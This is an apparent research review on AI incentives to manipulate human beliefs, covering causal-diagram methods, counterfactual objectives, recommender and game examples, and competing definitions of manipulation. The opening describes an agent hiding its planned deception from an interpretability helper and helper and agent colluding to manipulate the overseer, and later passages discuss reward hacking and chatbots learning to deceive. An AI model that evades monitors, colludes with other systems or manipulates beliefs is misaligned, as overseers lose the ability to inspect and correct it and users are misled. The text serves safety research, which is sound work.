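Ward and colleagues find that an agent can have an incentive to obscure its internal workings from a helper that reads them, because training on the resulting feedback also changes those workings. A network that learned to plan a deception in a form the interpretability tool couldn't recognise would get better feedback than one whose plan was easy to read.

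The helper and the agent might also work together. Scalable oversight often assumes that they are opponents, with the helper looking for faults that the agent tries to avoid. Depending on the goals they have learned, both might do better by jointly manipulating the person. Ward and colleagues point out that this could happen even if each considers only the current step. A helper that followed functional decision theory would choose as though it were setting its general policy, not just one action. It could recognise that its policy shapes how the agent learns to behave, and choose one that encourages cooperation.

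Developers can make a helper harder to deceive by giving it information that the agent cannot change. In the booking conversations, the tool produced its error message before the chatbot replied, so the reply could not alter it. A helper that showed the user this message would expose a false confirmation, however convincing. Developers could also give the helper a program's test results or the original text behind a summary, provided the agent cannot change them. Such records would be harder to find for a claim about the future or a question of taste.

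## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

Even after a designer removes an agent's incentive to change people's beliefs, the agent may still change them, because an action that raises its reward for some other reason can also affect what people think. Some of the incentive may also remain if the causal diagram leaves out a path or if the trained system pursues something other than its objective.

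### Posts that would have won anyway

In the original cat and panda example, the user had a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post, and scoring the recommender by the user's original opinion made it switch to cats. If that chance is 60%, five panda posts score about 1.38 clicks under the original opinion, against 0.97 for cats, so the recommender shows pandas. Most users click the first post and become devoted to pandas. This change doesn't raise the recommender's score, but an ordinary click maximiser would have shown them the same posts.

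| Chance of clicking the first panda post | Actual clicks, all pandas | Clicks at the original opinion, all pandas | Choice of a click maximiser | Choice when scored by original opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.11 | Cats | Cats |
| 40% | 2.00 | 0.66 | Pandas | Cats |
| 60% | 3.00 | 1.38 | Pandas | Pandas |

In this example, removing the incentive changes the recommender's choice only if the chance of a first click is between about 19% and 50%. This change protects people who are lukewarm about pandas, but people who already like pandas still get posts that strengthen the taste. Ward and colleagues list such feedback loops, including echo chambers and filter bubbles, as a problem that path-specific objectives don't help with. Adding an impact measure could help, but it would bring back some of the bad incentives.

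Influence can also come from the supply of posts. In a comment on a 2021 critique of the method, Holtman pointed out that a recommender can choose only among the posts it has. If all of them change people's opinions, opinions will change however the recommender chooses.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a doctoral thesis, gives this kind of influence a formal definition. Let $W$ be a variable such as the user's opinion, $\pi'$ a baseline policy and $\delta$ a measure of distance. In simplified form, there is an impact incentive on $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

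$$E[\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})] > c,$$

where $c$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. If the baseline is to show only cats, the recommender in the last row of the table has an impact incentive on the user's opinion but no instrumental control incentive. Despite the name, an impact incentive doesn't mean that the agent gains from the impact, only that doing its task as well as possible involves one.

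An impact incentive is much harder to rule out from a diagram than an instrumental control incentive. A diagram allows an impact incentive whenever the variable and the agent's utility are both downstream of the agent's decision, even if no path runs from the variable to the utility. Scoring by original opinions removes the arrow from changed opinions to reward but keeps the arrow from posts to opinions. To rule out side effects with the diagram alone, a designer would have to isolate people from the agent's output, which is impossible when they have to judge it.

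### A game that sells expensive weapons

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that the problem goes beyond side effects, because an agent scored by people's original opinions may behave as if it were still trying to change them. Such an objective is usually described as the reward the agent would have received with the original opinions, "everything else being equal". That phrase has no definite meaning until someone specifies what else is held equal.

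Their example is a mobile game in which an AI picks an opponent for each new player and tries to maximise what the player spends. The AI can pick a far stronger opponent with an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides the weapon was the reason and buys one. Let $R_0$ be the player's original ranking of the weapons, $R$ their ranking after the match and $K$ what they have learned about playing the game. To remove the incentive to change the ranking, the designer scores the AI by predicted spending with $R$ replaced by $R_0$ and $K$ left at its post-match value.

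This works if the ranking and the knowledge are independent. Suppose the game sells a plain longsword and a much more expensive sword with flames and sound effects, and the player starts out knowing that the two are equally effective. The player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent carries, so $K$ is the same. But seeing the flashy sword also makes the player overrate it, so an ordinary maximiser picks the opponent who carries it. With the ranking held at $R_0$, the player would buy the cheaper longsword in either case, so the AI gains nothing by picking that opponent.

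Even here, the two opponents tie under the new objective, which doesn't stop the AI from picking the flashy sword. Armstrong and Gorman acknowledge in a footnote that such methods often still allow bad policies and remove only part of the incentive towards them.

The method can fail outright if the flashy weapon is a mace. A mace is as effective as the longsword, but players use it differently. Someone who loses to an expert with a mace also starts to learn how to fight with one, so the ranking and the knowledge change together.

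| Opponent's weapon | Knowledge, $K$ | Ranking, $R$ | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | How to use a sword | Original | Longsword |
| Mace | How to use a mace | Mace overrated | Mace |
| Mace | How to use a mace | Original | Never observed |

To score the choice of a mace, the AI must predict the purchase in the last row, which never occurs. If it concludes from the other two rows that players buy the weapon they rank highest, it predicts a longsword, and the method works. But it could also conclude that players buy the weapon they have learned to use, which fits every match equally well. It then predicts a mace in the last row and matches new players with mace experts, as it did before the designer changed the objective.

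If players buy the mace because they can use it, the AI has predicted correctly and the inflated ranking is a side effect, like the growing taste for pandas. If they buy it because they overrate it, the prediction is wrong and the AI gets its reward through the manipulation the designer meant to exclude. The designer can't tell which is happening from records of matches and purchases.

Armstrong and Gorman expect the second kind of failure to be common. A manipulative action usually leaves other traces, such as new mace skills, and these traces will correlate with high spending. A model that learns from the data can use them instead of the ranking. Restoring the original ranking may weaken the correlation, but there is no general reason for it to disappear.

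More data may not solve the problem. One version of the method estimates the missing purchase from players whose ranking happened to stay the same:

$$P(U_c = u \mid \pi, R_0 = r) := P(U = u \mid \pi, R = r).$$

Here, $U$ is actual spending, $U_c$ is the spending the AI is scored on and $\pi$ is its choice of opponent. Suppose a longsword costs 5 and a mace 20, and 10,000 players lose to a mace-wielding opponent, after which all but ten overrate the mace. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. If all ten exceptions are such artists, the formula predicts that anyone with the original ranking would spend 20. The AI then picks a mace-wielding opponent for everybody because of the tastes of ten unusual people.

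Armstrong's earlier work avoids the difficulty by using a different kind of variable, a random future event that is independent of the agent's present actions. The agent acts as if the event will turn out a certain way, and its actions leave no traces that could stand in for the event. A person's beliefs can't play this role, because the agent's influence on them is the problem to be solved. Armstrong and Gorman are also unsure whether the independence holds when the agent imagines having followed another policy, as it does with a counterfactual reward function.

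### Replies to the critique

One of the researchers behind the method agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. The researcher explained that control incentives capture only the agent's instrumental goals, which is why Everitt and colleagues had begun to call them "instrumental control incentives". Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The researcher accepted that there might be "interesting subtleties" in this.

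The new name clarifies what the graphical test establishes, but it doesn't help a designer whose AI has credited the sale to the wrong cause. The diagram describes an objective that uses the right value for the missing purchase, but the AI maximises an estimate of that objective, and errors in the estimate can bring back an incentive.

Holtman objected to the example's diagram because it leaves out other ways an opponent can affect spending. For instance, an opponent who is sure to win and takes all the player's possessions forces the player to buy replacements. The diagram also has no arrow between the player's knowledge and their ranking, although the argument depends on a connection between them. In his redrawn version, the AI loses its instrumental control incentive on the ranking but can still influence it, and still has an incentive to maximise purchases.

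Holtman's remedy is to hold the player's knowledge at its original value too, which solves the problem with the mace and partly solves the problem of rare players. The designer could do the same with other variables, but each one would further weaken the AI's ability to increase real purchases. Holtman adds that a designer willing to go that far could more easily choose opponents with a random number generator.

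This may be a good answer in a game, since players lose little if the AI stops trying to sell them weapons. It is less attractive for the research assistant that cites a medical news site, because the assistant's job is to inform people.

Another commenter suggested that the counterexample might disappear if the opponent also affected spending directly, with no variable in between. Holtman replied that a modeller can draw an intermediate variable on an arrow or leave it out without changing the model's predictions. A direct arrow is therefore not a safeguard by itself, because the modeller may have left out the player's knowledge or something else that changes along with the ranking.

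### Beliefs that withstand accidental influence

Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if its remaining influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a state that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. Similarly, a website that makes users type "Delete my repo" before it deletes a project prevents accidents but doesn't hinder a saboteur.

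*An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs* (2022), the post that stated the general principle, assumes that human beliefs are stable in this sense. It compares them to a safe, which random tinkering is unlikely to open. The post describes the assumption as an oversimplification, since some information is dangerous or psychologically harmful regardless of why it is shown.

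The comparison with tinkering also makes the assumption look safer than it is. A recommender with no incentive to change opinions still searches hard for posts that people will click, which is very different from acting at random. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user whose current worldview makes the content that would radicalise them the most interesting to them. The recommender would find that content even with no incentive to change the user's politics.

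One such case is enough to show that a belief is unstable. Proving stability is much harder. A delicate state is by definition one that some actions can harm, and an agent might take one of those actions for an unrelated reason, so a proof would have to cover everything the agent might ordinarily do. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat stability as an empirical matter of degree. They add that earlier methods, including frozen preference models, counterfactual reward functions and decoupled approval, relied on an unacknowledged assumption of stability.

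They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. This hypothesis seems most plausible for settled views that people often hear challenged. Someone who gets most of their news from a single recommender has less of this protection.

To test for remaining influence, researchers could randomly assign people to either a recommender scored by their original opinions or a simple baseline, such as a chronological feed, and compare the two groups' opinions after several months. Carey notes that experiments can measure a variable's distribution under each of two policies, even though nobody can observe what one person would have thought under both. Researchers would have to compare whole distributions, because the average could stay the same if half the users moved to the left and half to the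 right. Even identical distributions wouldn't rule out harm, since people could have swapped positions with each other.

Factual beliefs need a different test, because people ought to revise them when they see evidence. Suppose the research assistant earns more for short answers and mentions only the three claims that the news site got right, because it happened to find them before the three that were wrong. The rater's trust in the site rises just as much as if the assistant had chosen the claims to mislead. The test should measure whether such accidents make people's beliefs less accurate. Researchers could run it on topics with known answers and check how often people accept false claims from an assistant that gains nothing by changing their trust.

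Most existing experiments don't test whether people's beliefs stay stable when an AI has no incentive to change them. When researchers tell an AI to persuade people, they learn whether beliefs can be manipulated. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues included a neutral agent, and some people still moved to a harmful option after talking to it. But everyone talked to some agent, so the result doesn't show how many would have changed their minds without talking to one. The drift under random recommendations in the recommender simulation isn't evidence about real people, because the programmers built it in.

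### Paths missing from the diagram

The result that no path means no incentive holds only if the diagram contains every path. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a missing arrow does not change the data. A decision $D$ is either 0 or 1, and another variable, $W$, copies it. In the true diagram, utility is $U = W + D$. In the faulty one, the arrow from $W$ to $U$ is missing and $U = 2D$. Both diagrams predict the same values of all three variables for every policy.

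In human feedback, let $D = 1$ mean that a chatbot writes confidently, $W = 1$ that the rater has come to see confidence as a sign of accuracy, and $U$ the rating. Under the true diagram, a rater whose opinion had not changed would give a confident reply a 1 instead of a 2, so the chatbot has an incentive to change that opinion. Under the faulty diagram, the rating would be 2 either way, so there is no incentive. Ordinary ratings can't show which diagram is right, however many are collected. To find out, someone would have to change the rater's opinion without changing the reply, perhaps by warning some raters beforehand that confident answers are often wrong.

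Carey considers the graphical tests most useful when experts know which variables affect which others but not how strongly. Carey thinks this will often be the case, because many of the causal relationships follow from how developers design the agent and its objective. That seems right for the software, but developers didn't design the raters, and they are most likely to make mistakes when drawing the causal diagram's arrows between a rater's beliefs.

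People whom the designer left out of the diagram can also create a path from users' opinions to the reward. Carey warns that if someone else observes an agent's policy and responds strategically, the agent may have incentives that the original diagram appears to rule out. For example, a recommender scored by a frozen model of users' opinions may still gain from making people fonder of pandas. If the writers who supply the posts notice the growing audience, they may put more effort into panda posts, which would then attract more clicks even from someone with the original opinions.

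The answer can also depend on which part of the system the modeller treats as the agent. Carey illustrates this with Q-learning, in which a system estimates the reward that each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole system and its utility is the real reward, the later state of the world lies on the path from action to reward, and an instrumental control incentive on that state is possible. If the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate, its utility is

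$$q(s,d) = E[R \mid s,d],$$

which is already fixed once it has picked an action $d$ in state $s$. The later state is then no longer on the path, and the incentive disappears from the diagram.

Because the software is identical in both cases, a developer could draw a diagram with no incentive to influence users' opinions without changing the recommender. If its estimates include the extra clicks from users who have grown fond of pandas, the recommender will show pandas, and Carey acknowledges that a harmful influence of this kind may still be finely tuned to the objective. Adding a second decision to the diagram for the part that learns the estimates, with accuracy as its goal, would not bring the incentive back. Carey hopes that more fundamental modelling assumptions could help settle what counts as a decision, but these still depend on how the modeller classifies the variables, and the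 problem remains open.

### What the trained system has learned

Even a correct and complete diagram describes only the environment and the training objective. An instrumental control incentive is defined by what would benefit an optimal agent, but training may produce a system that aims at something else. Ward and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, in which a system exploits a faulty objective, from misgeneralisation, in which it generalises in unintended ways from feedback that may be correct. For example, a chatbot that earns high ratings for honest answers might learn to aim for satisfied users, because honest answers always satisfied users in training. It may later give a false answer to someone who would find it more satisfying, although no rater rewarded it for deception.

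A system can also be wrong about what brings it reward. Carey defines an agent's intentions by its own beliefs about cause and effect, whereas an instrumental control incentive depends on the real environment. If developers remove the path to reward through raters' opinions from a model that has already learned to use it, the model may keep trying to change those opinions for some time. Checking for this is difficult because, as Carey points out, some systems may have no causal model of their environment, and whatever they have learned about it may be spread over millions of weights.

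A language model can learn manipulative habits without being rewarded for them, because it is first trained to imitate huge amounts of human writing, including advertising, propaganda and flattery. Later training with an objective that is indifferent to people's beliefs removes the incentive to manipulate them, but it doesn't discourage manipulative habits that don't lower the model's reward.

In the MONA programming task, the models kept up a good habit, writing varied tests, even though their first-step reward didn't favour it. A bad habit could survive in the same way. Training did remove a bad habit in the grid with the camera, but there the objective favoured a different action. Training a new agent for each round of feedback does little about inherited habits if every new agent starts from the same earlier model, as Anthropic's did.

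Rewarded misbehaviour can spread beyond the cases that developers fail to catch. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues using therapy and political conversations, a chatbot still became harmful even though a second model had screened out most of the harmful training examples. Something similar might happen if a designer removes the incentive from most, but not all, of a system's training. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if no rewarded examples remained.

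Developers could use retraining to find what causes a model's behaviour. Ward and colleagues draw a causal link from the way people give feedback to a network's internal workings if retraining the network under different feedback would change those workings. By the same reasoning, developers could train two models from the same earlier model, one with the path through raters' beliefs intact and one with it cut, and compare how often each misleads people. If both did so equally often, the path would probably not be the cause. The developers would then have to train against the misleading behaviour directly, which requires someone who can recognise it.

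## Which beliefs to protect and how much influence to allow

Suppose the panda posts accurately report an infection that visitors are catching at the local zoo's panda house, and the user has tickets for Saturday. Anyone who reads the first post sees why it matters and clicks all the others. The probabilities are the same as before, so a recommender scored by the user's original opinion still shows cats, which score 0.97 against 0.66 for pandas. An ordinary click maximiser would have given the user a 40% chance of hearing about the infection, but this recommender gives them no chance, although they would have been glad to know. This recommender shows the news only to people who already had a better than 50% chance of clicking the first panda post.

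The causal diagram is the same whether the posts inform the user, deceive them or give them a new hobby. Cutting the path through the user's opinion removes the reward for all three. To keep the reward for informing people, a designer needs something other than the diagram to tell which changes of belief are manipulative.

### Definitions of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews how philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists define manipulation. It finds that the definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that none is generally accepted.

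The incentive test classes influence as manipulative if the system gains reward from it. This is the easiest test to apply to a causal diagram, and a designer who used it would protect every belief on a path to the reward. But the recommender gains as much from true news about an infection as from a false rumour, so the test can't distinguish them. Some researchers accept this result and class all intentional influence as manipulative, even when it is harmless. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn, since its whole purpose is to change what students believe and students can consent to it. The test also misses manipulative habits that a language model learns from human writing.

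Requiring intent excludes accidental influence. By one definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it and benefits from it. A recommender that gains nothing from changing its users' opinions does not manipulate them in this sense, even if its posts change what most of them think. To apply the definition, a designer would have to find out what the system foresees. Baron, a philosopher whom Carroll and colleagues cite, requires only that a manipulator pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. A system that maximises clicks can fairly be described this way.

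Covertness depends on what the person knows. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an attempt to influence them and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree is being coerced. Manipulation works on people who don't know. This distinction is appealing because people can't refuse or resist influence they haven't noticed, but it is unclear what they have to know. The rater who saw three correct claims from the medical news site knew that the research assistant was trying to convince them, but not that it had left out three wrong ones. Whether the influence was covert depends on whether the rater had to know about the omission or only about the assistant's aim.

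A designer who used this test couldn't list the critical beliefs, because the same belief can change openly on one occasion and covertly on another. They would have to classify messages instead, and asking people what they noticed is an unreliable way to do that. People may misunderstand how a system works, and asking whether it changed their behaviour can prompt them to say it did.

In an online exchange about defining manipulation as intentional and covert influence, a critic doubted that "covert" means anything a recommender could be optimising against. The critic argued that any post might appeal to somebody's biases, so what counts as covert depends on the observer and on social norms. A defender replied that a system can become covert without being trained to, as long as nobody trains it not to, because covert influence may be the easiest way to get reward.

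The critic still thought an objective definition was possible and based one on a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all influence between a system and its surroundings. A bacterium admits some substances through channels in its membrane, but anything that pierces the membrane gets in without its control. Manipulation would be influence that gets into a person without their control in the same way. The defender pointed out that all information reaches people through their eyes and ears and changes their brains. To use the definition, someone would have to describe a mental membrane that ordinary information passes through properly and covert information bypasses. That seems no easier than the original problem, and the defender suspected that the critic really meant influence that bypasses a person's rational deliberation.

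Several definitions of manipulation refer directly to deliberation. The one by Kenton and colleagues, for instance, covers influence that bypasses it. A designer who adopted this test would protect the way people reason and leave their conclusions free to change. In RLHF, the critical beliefs would then be standards such as "confident answers are accurate", while beliefs about particular facts would not need protection. That is a much shorter list, but the test gives some odd results. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition might include a story that plays on the reader's emotions. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may also bypass deliberation, yet many people wouldn't call them manipulative. The test also allows the selective evidence about the news site, because the rater reasoned correctly from everything they saw. Other philosophical accounts, which treat manipulation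 as trickery, would call that evidence manipulative.

The remaining test is harm, and Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This gives sensible results for the infection and for an unreliable news site, but it requires the designer to know which beliefs leave people better off. Designers often can't judge this for political views and other delicate states.

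### One set of numbers and two verdicts

A fuller description of the person doesn't settle the matter either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a model called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Each possible state of mind, $\theta$, has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, and an action can change both the world and the person:

$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

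Here $\theta$ includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The designer knows every $R_\theta$ and exactly how each action changes $\theta$, so nothing is left to measure, but the designer still has to choose which $\theta$ to use to score each step.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self at the next step. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to showing the theories, while Bob the conspiracy theorist gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to showing them. The totals over three steps, starting with ordinary Bob, are as follows.

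| Whose judgement counts | Never show conspiracies | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

Most people would say the top row gives the right answer. The paper then applies the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge −100, and energised Diana rates it 100. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. No rule that uses only the numbers can do both, because the numbers are the same in both cases. The model leaves out whatever distinguishes the cases, such as the falsity of the theories or the value of exercise.

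Someone could object that if the change really harms Bob, his original self should rate it far below −100. According to the paper, the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to win the contest, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The paper compares eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose judgement they use. The table below shows what each recommends for Bob and for Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life.

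| Notion | What scores the AI's actions | Ordinary Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's judgement at each step | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
| Final reward | Their judgement at the end | Show conspiracies | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Their judgement at the start | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgement they would have had at each step without the AI | Do nothing | Encourage him |
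| Constrained real-time reward | Their judgement at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how it develops | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Their present judgement of the immediate step | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | One judgement that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement they could come to hold | Do nothing | Do nothing |

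Derek's case matters for the design principle because the initial and natural-shifts notions resemble the remedies of scoring an agent by people's original or counterfactual beliefs. Neither notion rewards the assistant for changing Derek's mind. But the assistant still leads him into the life he originally wanted, which changes his mind, and keeps him there however unhappy he becomes.

Scoring by original beliefs can also preserve a bad starting point. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his preferences and later gave up the theories on his own, the system would show him conspiracy content until he believed them again. Recording his preferences again at that point wouldn't necessarily help, because he would ask for more of the same content.

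ParetoUD, one of two notions that the paper introduces, is the most cautious. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy can improve on for one state of mind without being worse for another. This protects Bob and Derek, but it also forbids the trainer from ever nudging Diana. Similarly, if clicks stand in for the user's judgement and cat posts are the default, a user who doesn't yet know the news about the zoo can block it. The informed user would click all five panda posts, but the uninformed user rates them at 0.66, against 0.97 for the cat posts.

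The paper concludes that designers must either allow only influence that is better than inaction by every standard, which often results in a system that does nothing, or judge for themselves which influence is acceptable, which sometimes causes harm. Its small, invented examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The paper still gives grounds for cautious optimism, because people help friends and students whose preferences are changing, and usually do so acceptably without a theory of what is optimal.

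### Asking people how they want to change

People often have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to enjoy exercise. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender can't respect its users' autonomy without taking meta-preferences into account. People seek some changes in their preferences for themselves, and may welcome these changes whether or not the recommender caused them.

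Meta-preferences supply some of what was missing from the comparison of Bob and Diana. Bob might say that he never wants to become a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, even from the couch, might say that she would like to be more active. The user at the zoo could ask for health warnings but no new hobbies. A designer would then protect the beliefs each person wants protected, without needing one list for everybody. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* acknowledges that its model can't express such wishes directly and suggests extending it so that people can rate a change from one state of mind to another.

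A company would have to ask users about these wishes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook's owner, Meta, could ask people how much time they want to spend on the site next month and take the answer into account. It could also ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. But according to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), recommender systems have largely abandoned users' stated preferences, such as ratings, because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. A company that earns money from clicks also has little reason to help someone who wants to click less.

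People's wishes about themselves can also conflict over time. In another example from the 2024 comparison of alignment notions, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can honor her first request only by overruling what she wants now, but the first request was pointless if she can cancel it this way. The designer again has to decide which request has authority.

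An agent can influence meta-preferences too. Bob the conspiracy theorist would probably be glad he had learned "the truth", so if his later approval earns reward, the agent is rewarded for changing people so that they approve. Asking people beforehand avoids this if the agent hasn't yet influenced them, but they may reject changes they would have welcomed once they understood them. Carroll and colleagues add that satisfying some meta-preferences may be unethical, so the designer can't leave every decision to the user.

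### Governing influence openly

If some judgement about good and bad influence is unavoidable, a designer could state it openly and build it into the system, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that people form many of their preferences by interacting with tools, institutions and each other, so no system that people use for long can be neutral. Teachers and public health agencies already try to shape preferences on purpose. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that some students based their educational preferences on mistaken ideas about learning, and that correcting those ideas changed their preferences.

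Their proposed system pursues an estimate of the person's well-being, but only by means that satisfy five constraints, which they also call meta-preferences:

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement** requires the person, looking back, to accept what happened.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast the system changes preferences.
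- **Epistemic integrity** forbids making factual errors worse.
- **Empowerment** keeps the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

The constraint on factual errors does what the arrow in the diagram could not. If $b_t$ is a belief that affects the person's preferences and $\mathcal{E}$ measures its factual error, the requirement is

$$E[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t).$$

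True news about the infection satisfies the constraint. The research assistant's selective evidence violates it, because the three results it showed raised the rater's trust in the news site, when all six would have lowered it. But only someone who knows about the other three results can detect this. The constraint also doesn't cover tastes or moral views, which have no factual error to measure.

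For those, the main protection is the limit on influence. Let $\pi_0$ be a baseline policy and $d$ a measure of distance between states of mind. Then

$$\Delta_t = d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max},$$

where $B$ is the total influence allowed and $\delta_{\max}$ the most allowed at one step. This answers the question of how much influence to permit with a number, but nobody knows what the number should be. Kanwal and Tran leave both limits, the distance and the baseline for further research. They suggest that the baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor, which would permit far more change than a comparison with no tutor at all.

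A limit of this kind leaves the causal path in place. An agent that gains when readers grow fonder of pandas would still gain up to the limit, and would have reason to use all the influence it is allowed on whichever changes raised its reward most. The formula also compares averages, so it can miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward notion because it relies on the person's judgement at the end. Only the other constraints could therefore protect Bob. The framework is a sketch that Kanwal and Tran have not tested. Its practical advantage over a hidden judgement is that other people can see and argue about the baseline and the limits.

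### Leaving beliefs alone

The case for a stricter rule rests on distrust of whoever would set those limits. A company that decides which changes are improvements will be tempted to approve changes that make money. If it is forbidden to try to change people at all, nobody has to trust its judgement or check how it applied its own limits. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* suggests asking whether anyone should build a system that can't do anything clearly better than inaction.

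Kanwal and Tran reply that inaction can't be the standard, because a system could always satisfy ParetoUD by doing nothing. They also think a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for people whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. "No influence" also needs a definition. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender means random posts, posts sorted by date, a competitor's recommender or no platform, each of which would leave people with different opinions.

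Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This supports leaving people's beliefs alone. But the participants also consumed less news, so removing Facebook's influence also removed some information.

A designer may be able to reward useful information without rewarding changed opinions. Suppose editors who already know about the infection add a bonus whenever a user reads one post about it, while the recommender's clicks are still scored using the user's original opinion. The editors' view of the news doesn't depend on how the recommender affected the user, so the bonus creates no incentive to make anyone fonder of pandas. With a bonus worth one click, a panda post followed by four cat posts scores 1.18, compared with 1.06 for five panda posts and 0.97 for five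 cat posts, so the recommender reports the infection once and then goes back to cat posts.

With a bonus of 0.4 clicks, the recommender puts the panda post last, where the user has a 2.5% chance of reading it. A bonus above 0.5 clicks moves the post to the front and raises the chance to 40%. By choosing the bonus, the editors decide how much the user ought to know, and they can do this only for news whose importance they can judge without asking the user.
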